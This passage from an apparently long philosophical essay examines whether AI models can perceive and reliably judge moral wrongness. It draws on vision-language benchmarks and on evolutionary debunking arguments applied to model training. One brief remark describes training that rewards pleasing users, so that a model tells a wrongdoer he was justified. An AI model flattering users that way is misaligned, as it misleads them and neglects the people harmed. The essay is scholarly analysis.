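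The researchers then read the models' reasoning on 100 tasks. More than 70% of the errors were failures of normative reasoning, such as treating an unsuitable action as sensible or putting the wrong norm first, and fewer than 25% were failures of perception. If those shares hold across the whole test, less than 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were wrong because of perception (a quarter of the 46.3% it got wrong). Correcting all of these errors would raise its score to about 65% at most.

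But that calculation depends on what counts as perception. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. It may have detected every arm and leg correctly but failed to recognise what the people were doing. Rezaei and colleagues group misreading a situation with failures of normative knowledge rather than failures of perception. But a witness who mistakes a tyre-slashing for a tyre change is wrong about the base facts, and her moral principles may be fine.

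### Answers without a menu

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, object that agents in the real world don't get a list of options. A model that can recognise the best of five actions might not have thought of that action on its own. It can also pick a defensible action because it noticed the wrong details in the scene.

They also found problems with EgoNormia's answers that would make a model lose marks for a correct response. In one clip, someone is halfway through mowing a strip of lawn, and the supposedly best action is to rake up the clippings. Raking makes sense later, but the immediate task is to keep mowing safely. In another clip, the official answer focuses on a bottle and neglects a child's safety.

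For their own test, researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes on each of 190 clips. They listed the visible facts, the reasons those facts supported, and the reasonable next actions those reasons supported. They could not use thick terms like "rude" in the facts. On average they listed about seven facts, five reasons and three actions per clip. An AI system wrote the lists for another 1,230 clips. The models saw about five seconds of each clip as still frames and had to come up with actions themselves.

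In the main comparison, a model gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well its actions match the researchers' (A), another for its facts (F), and another for attaching the right facts and reasons to each action (S). The overall score is the geometric mean:

R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

This lowers the score of a model that is bad at one part. With F = S = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.63, but R is 0.43.

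GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.385, and the weakest scored 0.317. Models usually did best on facts and often did worst on actions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.423 for facts, 0.379 for support and 0.368 for actions. This resembles the pattern in EgoNormia, where models mostly recognized what was in the scene but failed to identify the appropriate action.

But some actions scored low because the researchers' lists were incomplete. An auditor reviewed 216 actions with low or middling scores and found that some were reasonable but missing from the lists, while others were listed in different words. Correcting for this raised the average action score in the sample from 0.319 to 0.360, above the 0.338 for support. Facts still scored highest, at 0.401.

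Li and colleagues warn against reading R as a percentage of competence, and a small trial with people shows why. Three people each watched the same 30 clips and wrote down one action for each. Their actions scored 0.257 for similarity to the researchers' lists, whereas the models' chosen actions scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the people wrote one short action, watched moving video, and may not have known activities such as bouldering. But the trial does show that a sensible answer can score badly. Nobody has yet measured how well people do at the whole task.

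The overall score, R, is also fairly insensitive to the quality of reasons. When Li and colleagues kept the facts and actions in their own lists but replaced every reason with a platitude such as "This is safer," R fell only from 0.996 to 0.804, while the support score, S, fell to 0.524. S is therefore the better measure of whether a model acts for the right reasons.

### Does a description do as well?

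Rezaei and colleagues also tested some models on written descriptions of the clips, produced by Gemini 1.5 Flash, instead of the videos. All four models that took the test both ways did better with the videos. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 39.8% with the videos and 21.0% with the descriptions. The researchers conclude that language misses things like spatial relationships and visible emotions. That may be so, but any short description leaves out things that a longer one could have included. And o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 41.5% from the descriptions alone, slightly better than GPT-4o did with the videos.

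Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. They presented moral dilemmas as plain text, as a video-game-style picture with the text printed in it, and as the model's own caption of that picture together with its transcription of the text. In one set of dilemmas, acting would sacrifice some people to save others. With plain text, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when ten people would die to save one, to 0.6 when one would die to save ten. With the picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 however many people would die or be saved. Most models responded to captions much as they did to plain text. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent across the three formats than most models, and a larger Qwen model was more consistent than a smaller one.

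Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures trigger something like fast human intuition, which overrides the models' more careful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models made poor use of text inside the pictures. The researchers found that every model could copy out the text almost perfectly, but a model that can copy out a number may still not use it when answering a different question.

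So a model can reach different verdicts from a picture and a description, and its verdict on a picture isn't simply an inference from the caption it would have written. These results fall well short of showing moral perception. The extra information in EgoNormia's videos may have been ordinary base facts, and Yang and colleagues' pictures made the verdicts *less* responsive to what was at stake. Fast inference still seems the better description of how current models get from picture to verdict, though the inference starts from vectors rather than sentences. These experiments can't settle the matter, because they compare answers and don't locate where in the network the verdict forms.

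### Failing to see and failing to weigh

A model may classify an innocent act as wrong because it failed to detect a base fact, or because it detected the fact but gave it no weight. A better camera or encoder might fix the first error but would not fix the second.

When vision models make mistakes, they often misidentify what people are doing rather than which objects are present. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) reports that LaViLa, an older model trained on millions of clips, scored 74% on nouns but only 47% on verbs in a test of first-person video. Such a model might recognise a man, a tool and a tyre but be unable to tell whether the man is slashing the tyre or mending it.

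*VideoNorms* (2025), a test that uses clips from American and Chinese shows, distinguishes between noticing cues and interpreting them when scoring explanations out of five. An explanation gets one or two points if it misses cues in the clip, three if it identifies the cues but doesn't reason about them, and four or five if it interprets them as people from the culture would.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that current models fail to take images into account. The researchers paired each of 8,444 computer-generated pictures with several written actions. People rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and said whether their rating depended on the text, the picture or both. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but people rated it as neutral when the picture showed someone visibly overheated, a concerned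 older adult and a public place in daylight. They rated pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle as bad whatever the picture showed.

Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, then rated the same actions. When people's average ratings of two actions for one picture differed by at least a point, the models ranked the actions in the same order only 53 to 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Individual annotators agreed with the other two annotators about 72% of the time. The models did worst when one action's rating depended on the picture alone and the other's on picture and text together.

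Park and colleagues also had the models explain their ratings, and used another AI system to judge what each explanation relied on. In cases where people said the picture mattered, between 54% and 79% of explanations did not rely on it, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had the 79% figure, although it almost never invented visual details. It could describe the overheated person accurately and then base its verdict on the text alone. Even when an explanation seemed to rely on the picture, replacing the picture with a grey patch often left the rating unchanged.

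The automated judge agreed with human judges on only 71.5% of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the results with grey patches support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on how the automated judge assessed each new rating.

A tester could find out which error a model has made by using a clip in which a woman hands the man a knife and nods at the tyres. The tester tells the model that the woman owns the car, then asks it to judge the clip, to say what the woman did, and finally to judge a written account that includes her actions.

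| Error | Reports that she handed him the knife | Verdict on the clip | Verdict on the written account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see the fact | No | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Sees it but doesn't use it | Yes | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Gives it no weight even in writing | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |

Many of the failures that Park and colleagues found belong in one of the last two rows. Describing the relevant content of the pictures in words would show which row each one belongs in.

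### The slashed tyres on video

Without the tester's help, such a clip would not show who owned the car. Footage of the original case would not show consent or purpose either. Consent may have been given by phone that afternoon, and the man might be acting from spite or trying to stop a kidnapping.

The tests leave out things a witness would notice. Rezaei and colleagues sampled one frame per second, so the frames could miss someone stabbing a tyre. Neither EgoNormia nor NoRA uses sound, so if a neighbour called "Go ahead!" from her window, the images would show her with her mouth open but leave out what she said.

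A system has to fill these gaps with general knowledge: that a parked car nearly always belongs to somebody, that people seldom destroy their own tyres, and that someone who keeps glancing over his shoulder probably doesn't want the owner to see him. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 95 of every 100 tyre-slashings are wrongful, which makes the odds 19 to 1. Now a woman appears in the clip, holding a torch for the man. Say that this happens in half of innocent slashings, where the owner may be helping, but in only one in 20 wrongful ones, where she would be an accomplice. The odds fall to

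19 × (0.05 / 0.5) = 1.9 to 1,

so the probability that the act is wrongful drops from 95% to about 66%. A system that didn't know how owners and accomplices behave could detect the torch perfectly and learn nothing from it. One that did know would have good reason to ask who the woman was. NoRA's annotators could record missing facts of this kind, and a good test would give models credit for naming them.

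A human onlooker needs the same general knowledge. Some onlookers may also have seen that car outside that house for years, but a stranger in the street has not, and neither has a model that sees only the clip. Needing background knowledge therefore doesn't disqualify a machine from seeing that an action is wrong, unless it disqualifies people too. For a fair comparison, a tester should show the stranger and the model the same silent clip, ask each whether the man is doing something wrong, and then tell both that the car is his own.

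## Whether evolution or training could produce reliable moral judgement

The premises of *debunking arguments* are that a belief loses its justification if its causes had nothing to do with its truth, and that moral beliefs have such causes. Suppose a person and a model watch a clip of a man with a knife, and both condemn him. They may agree because he is doing wrong, or because the person inherited her standards from ancestors who needed to get along with their neighbours and the model learned its standards from people like her.

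### Street and Joyce

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts with judgements that nearly everyone makes, such as that our survival matters, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should help those who help us. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants. Street thinks selection acted on basic tendencies rather than on full moral judgements. A chimpanzee's sense that grooming calls for grooming in return is one such tendency, and she thinks tendencies like it influenced what people later judged. If we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs that aren't their own, we would presumably think differently about infanticide.

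Realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street asks how those truths are related to the selection that influenced our judgements, and argues that neither possible answer is acceptable:

- **There is no relation.** Selection then pushed our judgements around as wind and tide push a boat whose crew wants to reach Bermuda. The boat might get there, but only by luck, so most of our moral judgements are probably false.
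- **Selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths.** Street thinks this is poor science, because a simpler explanation is available. People who judge that they should feed their children tend to feed them, and more of those children survive, whether or not the judgement is true. The simpler explanation also covers our tendency to favour our own group, which many of us now think is a mistake.

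In her view, careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can test moral judgements only against other moral judgements, and the same causes influenced all of them.

Street finds it far-fetched that most of our moral judgements are false, so she concludes that realism is false. Richard Joyce starts from similar premises but concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, points out that we normally respond as Joyce does when we discover that a belief came from an unreliable source. If you learn that the man who told you about a new species of bird is a pathological liar, you stop believing in the bird rather than concluding that facts about birds depend on what people believe.

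### From selection to training

Street adds that natural selection is only one example, and that any influence on our judgements would raise the same problem if it was extensive enough and the best explanation of it didn't involve moral truths. She doesn't discuss machines, but training seems to be an influence of this kind.

Suppose that writers who describe a certain kind of act go on to call it either "wrong" or "fine", and that a share p of them choose "wrong". If a model gives "wrong" the probability q, its average score in training is in effect

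p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. Whether the act really is wrong doesn't appear in the formula. If nine in ten writers approve of a cruel custom, the best-scoring model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.1. Training on ratings has a similar result, with the raters' approval in place of the writers' words.

The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* reports that some philosophers accuse language models of bullshit, which they define as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. The charge is partly right, because the training formula doesn't mention truth. But models still learn that fire burns, because nearly everyone writes that it does, having been burned themselves. Training therefore passes on whatever connection the writers had with the facts. A model can inherit a connection with moral features only if people's moral judgements track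 those features, which the debunkers deny.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad say that the implications of evolutionary debunking arguments for AI have been neglected. They argue that these arguments make it hard even to state the problem of aligning AI systems with the right values, let alone solve it.

Training also adds its own influences on a model's moral judgements, such as the developer's policies and rewards for pleasing users. For example, a man who has slashed his neighbour's tyres would rather hear that he was justified, so he may rate that answer more highly, and the neighbour has no chance to rate it.

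In one respect, though, a machine may do better than we do. A woman judging her own brother may bend the rules for him. A model has no family to favour, which spares it some biases of this kind, but it will still learn biases that people have turned into general principles, such as that family comes first, if most writers think so. Developers can also retrain a model on different text to find out which verdicts depend on which causes, which nobody can do with evolution. Retraining doesn't show them which causes lead to the truth.

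### Enoch's third factor

Two clocks can agree without either affecting the other if the same person set both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, uses this kind of explanation, which he calls a pre-established harmony, to show how moral beliefs could match independent moral truths. The factor that links them is survival:

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
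2. Selection favoured people whose judgements helped them to survive.
3. Such people tend to judge that what promotes survival is good.
4. Given the first step, many of these judgements are true.

If this is right, the match isn't luck, even though moral truths never caused anything.

The obvious objection is that the first step is itself a moral judgement, the kind of judgement the debunker has called into question. Defenders can answer that we also explain why eyesight is reliable by using facts we learned through eyesight. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, list 17 philosophers who have advanced or defended replies of this general kind, and argue against such replies.

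Almost anyone could use the same pattern of explanation, which is one reason to be dissatisfied with it. A man raised to revere the nobility could say that rank is good, that his upbringing favoured judgements that uphold rank, and that many of his judgements are therefore true. His explanation is as neat as Enoch's. Someone can tell the two apart if she is already sure that survival is good and that rank isn't, but she can't learn that from the explanations themselves.

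Enoch doesn't extend his explanation to machines. To extend it, we would have to find something that training favours and that is also good. Predicting the next word correctly isn't good in the way that survival might be. Approval is more promising, because raters usually prefer advice that would leave them better off. If it is good for people to be better off, training for approval also pushes a model towards some true verdicts.

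But that link is weaker than Enoch's. Raters usually judge advice before anyone has lived with the results, and most of the people affected by an act never rate the advice behind it. Developers could strengthen the link by consulting the neighbour as well as the man with the knife, and asking both again a month later.

### Crocodiles, lions and numbers

Evolution also produced our eyes, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to distrust them. If debunking arguments undermined perception as well as morality, the arguments would have to be flawed.

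Dogramaci, in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, notes that our ancestors wouldn't have lasted long if they couldn't see crocodiles in the river, but that we can be much less confident that evolution selected for reliable moral thinking. Street similarly argues that we can't explain why it was useful to believe that a predator was coming without mentioning predators, but we can explain why it was useful to believe that children deserve care without mentioning whether they do. According to Michael Huemer's *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), the difference is that factual beliefs help us choose the means to our ends, while moral beliefs affect which ends we choose. Accurate beliefs about means usually help a creature to reproduce, but the ends that most help it to reproduce may or may not be good.

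That seems a good answer about perception, but arithmetic is harder to defend. Joyce says that we can't explain how believing 1 + 1 = 2 helped our ancestors unless we assume it is true. In Clarke-Doane's example, there is one lion to the left of the bushes and one to the right. Someone who thinks that 1 + 1 = 0 may walk out and get eaten. But a fact about lions explains why someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 survives. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and neither is in both places, there are exactly two. Logicians can state this using only words like "some", "not" and "the same as", without referring to numbers. So truths about numbers may play no more part in explaining our beliefs than moral truths do, and a debunker who rejects moral beliefs must explain why she keeps arithmetical ones.

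Even if arithmetic and ethics are alike in this way, developers can't check a model's moral verdicts the way they can check its sums with a calculator or use the rules of chess to determine who won a game.

Some realists defend the explanation that Street calls poor science. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. The explanation is easiest to follow if moral features are natural ones. For example, if wrongness were a tendency to wreck cooperation, our ancestors would have gained from noticing it. Street replies that we would still need to know that wrongness is this natural property and not some other, and that we would have to use the same suspect judgements to find out. Koon (2021) treats the discovery that morality was selected to promote cooperation as a reason to think that our moral judgements are unreliable. Similarly,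 even if a model became excellent at detecting threats to cooperation, we would still have to ask whether it was detecting wrongness.

### If moral truth depends on attitudes

Street escapes her own dilemma by denying that moral truths are independent of what we value. On the constructivist view she uses as an example, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that he has that reason would survive when he tested all his value judgements against one another. Evolution supplied many of the attitudes he starts with, and his reasons depend on which judgements would survive, so it is no coincidence that we value much of what is valuable. We can still make mistakes. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment, for example, is wrong if that judgement wouldn't survive the testing.

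For a constructivist, text and ratings are evidence about attitudes that help to determine moral truth, though what people say may differ from what they would say after testing their judgements. A constructivist would want a model to help with this testing, for example by pointing out where a user's judgements conflict.

On the version of the view that Street gives as an example, what the man with the knife has reason to do depends on his own attitudes. If he is spiteful and would remain so after any amount of reflection, he may have no reason to spare his neighbour's tyres. Many people will see this as an objection. Oddly, the view also implies that a model with values of its own could reflect perfectly, disagree with us about what it has reason to do, and not be mistaken. On this view, people who want help with their own decisions should want a model that reasons from their values, not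 its own.

### Discounting suspect intuitions

Huemer accepts much of the debunkers' evidence but remains a realist and an intuitionist. He treats a suspect cause as a defeater that removes the support an intuition would have given, without showing that the intuition is false. If we learn that evolution produced our revulsion at incest, the revulsion is no longer good evidence that incest is wrong, but we have gained no evidence that it is permissible.

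He also thinks that each suspect cause pushes in a particular direction, so we can correct for it. Evolution should bias us towards conduct that helps us reproduce, culture towards our own society's customs, and self-interest towards ourselves. He proposes four rules:

- Look for a large body of intuitions that fit together, and don't put great weight on any single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that are peculiar to your culture, or that favour its practices over those of others.
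- Distrust intuitions in favour of conduct that would help people to reproduce, especially if they clash with your other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour you.

Huemer gives special weight to what he calls formal intuitions, which don't evaluate anything in particular. One is that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. It is hard to see why evolution or culture would have given us that idea. Yet it can conflict with ordinary moral beliefs. Suppose that one action lowers Ann's well-being by 1 unit and raises Ben's by 2, and that another lowers Ben's by 1 and raises Ann's by 2. Many people think it is wrong to harm someone just to give someone else a slightly larger benefit, so each action seems wrong. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben each 1 unit better off, which seems fine. We have to give up the formal principle, revise the ban on harming, or explain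 why the ban doesn't apply to one action when we also perform the other. Huemer leaves the choice open but thinks such cases show how an intuitionist could end up rejecting a large part of common-sense morality.

Cecchini and colleagues wanted to remove bias from the way researchers collect people's intuitions. Huemer's rules instead concern the content of an intuition, so we can apply them to any judgement, including a model's. He doesn't consider models, and the causes that make their judgements suspect are partly different. A model's verdict might favour the user, the developer, or the culture that wrote most of the training text. A tester can also remove such a cause rather than just allow for it. She could describe the slashing twice with the same facts, once as the man would and once as his neighbour would. If the verdict favours whoever is asking, she should discount it.

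The rules may discard some true judgements along with the biased ones. Evolution would have favoured the beliefs that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, and both seem true. Huemer can keep them because they fit well with our other intuitions. But Street can reply that all these intuitions might fit together because they have the same cause.

### What sensitivity and safety can test

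Clarke-Doane asks what is supposed to be wrong with a belief whose causes don't involve its truth. One answer is that the belief is insensitive, meaning that we would have held it even if it had been false. The philosopher Michael Ruse imagines two worlds that are identical except that only one has an objective morality, and says that people in both would think and act the same way.

But if basic moral principles are necessary truths, Ruse's second world is impossible, and the question of what we would believe if cruelty weren't wrong has no ordinary answer. We could still try to answer it by considering impossible situations. But as Clarke-Doane points out, if atoms arranged in the shape of a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed in the chair, and we don't normally take this as a reason to doubt that chairs exist.

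Clarke-Doane notes the irony that the debunkers' own story suggests our moral beliefs are safe. If a moral principle couldn't have been false, our belief in it is unsafe only if we could easily have believed a different principle. But debunkers say that evolution pushed us firmly towards the principles we have, and the firmer the push, the harder it would have been to believe anything else.

This defends moral beliefs only if debunking evidence can't undermine them in some other way. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020), in *Modal Security*, examine the principle that evidence can undermine a belief, rather than show it to be false, only by giving us reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive. Clarke-Doane says it is uncertain whether this principle is true.

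Even if it is, the result shows only that our moral principles are safe *if they are true*. If evolution had bound us just as firmly to a false principle, we would be wrong in every nearby situation and feel equally sure. Koon argues that the debunker's case is fairly secure if we accept *calibrationism*, which says roughly that your confidence in a judgement should match how reliable you have independent reason to think you are. A calibrationist wouldn't count the safety result as an independent reason, because it assumes that the principle is true.

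Clarke-Doane is writing only about people. Models' moral judgements are less safe than people's, because a developer could easily have hired other raters, used other text or started the network with different random numbers. Researchers could repeat the later stages of a model's training 20 times with such changes. Suppose all 20 versions classify torturing someone for fun as wrong, but only 11 classify lying to protect a friend as wrong. If both judgements are true, only the one about torture is safe, because training could easily have produced the opposite judgement about lying.

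Sensitivity is still a useful test of verdicts on particular actions, because a tester can change who owns the car and see whether the verdict changes. But this only tests how a model applies its principles. A model that applied the principle that slashing tyres is wrong only when the owner is rich would change its verdict whenever the tester switched between rich and poor owners, and many of its verdicts would be wrong.

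### The calibration problem

We can't measure how often a moral judge is right without relying on other moral judges. Snoswell and colleagues found that most studies use answer keys, which rely on the judgements of crowdworkers and experts.

A small calculation, which assumes only two possible verdicts, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a tester is right with probability t and a model with probability m, whatever the correct verdict is, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

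tm + (1 − t)(1 − m).

If the tester and the model agree on 74% of cases, the tester might be right 80% of the time and the model 90%, or the other way round. The tester might always be right, and the model 74% of the time. Or the tester might be right only 20% of the time and the model 10%, so that both are right in 2% of cases and both wrong in 72%. Street worries about this last possibility, and the level of agreement can't rule it out.

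Adding a third independent judge narrows the possibilities to two. If the model agrees with the third judge on 66% of cases, and the tester agrees with the third judge on 62%, then either the model, the tester and the third judge are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, or they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Three judges can therefore measure one another's reliability without an answer key, except that they can't tell whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong.

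We can settle that with a modest moral assumption, for example that anyone who consistently condemns torture for fun does better than chance. A determined debunker will reject even this, but most people have far more reason to believe it than to believe any theory about the origins of morality. The calculation also assumes that each judge is equally reliable on every case, but a model that is right about clear cases such as torture may be wrong about harder ones, such as lying to protect a friend.

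A more serious weakness is the assumption that the judges' mistakes are independent, which is hard to defend when the judges are language models.

### When five models agree

Huemer uses an example about witnesses to answer Street's claim that reflection can't correct a contaminated set of judgements. A detective separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same licence number for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. Most are wrong, but the two who agree are probably right, because the chance that any two of the six would guess the same wrong number is only about 1 in 145 million. Huemer thinks true intuitions might likewise stand out by fitting together, even if most intuitions were false.

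Agreement on a moral verdict is weaker evidence than agreement on a licence plate, because there are far fewer possible answers. If six witnesses guess between "wrong" and "not wrong", at least three of them will give the same answer. Models that learned from the same text can also agree because they share a source, like witnesses who all read the same newspaper report before giving their accounts.

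Suppose a model calls an act wrong 80% of the time when it is wrong and 20% of the time when it isn't. Because 80% is four times 20%, a verdict of "wrong" should multiply our odds that the act is wrong by four. If five such models make their mistakes independently and all say "wrong", the odds are multiplied by 4⁵ = 1,024. If the other four copy the first, the odds are multiplied only by four.

Real models will be somewhere in between. To see where, suppose that on a share c of cases all five repeat a common source, which is as reliable as a single model, and that otherwise they judge independently. When all five say "wrong", the odds go up by a factor of

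(0.8c + 0.8⁵(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.2⁵(1 − c)).

| Share of cases on which the models repeat a common source | Factor for five matching verdicts | Probability that the act is wrong, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 143 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 18 | 94.9% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 84.9% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% |

Even a little copying removes most of the value of models' agreement as evidence. Five independent models would almost never all be wrong together, so when five models are all wrong, the cause is nearly always a shared source.

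A tester could use the mistakes models share on factual questions as a rough guide to how often they share moral ones, which we can't count directly because we have no answer key. If two models each get 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of the questions. If both are wrong on 15%, they share three quarters of their errors. The overlap could well be larger in ethics, where developers have fewer ways to notice and correct mistakes.

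Models disagree with each other on many moral questions, but that doesn't make them independent on the questions where they agree. If nearly all the text they learned from takes one side of a question, five models that also take that side probably deserve little more weight than one.

Developers could make agreement between models more informative by training them on text with as little in common as possible, for example one on classical Chinese and another on modern Spanish. If both classified slashing a neighbour's tyres as wrong, we could rule out many local prejudices as the explanation. But evolution, the influence that worries Street, could still explain the agreement, because writers of classical Chinese and modern Spanish had the same evolutionary ancestors.
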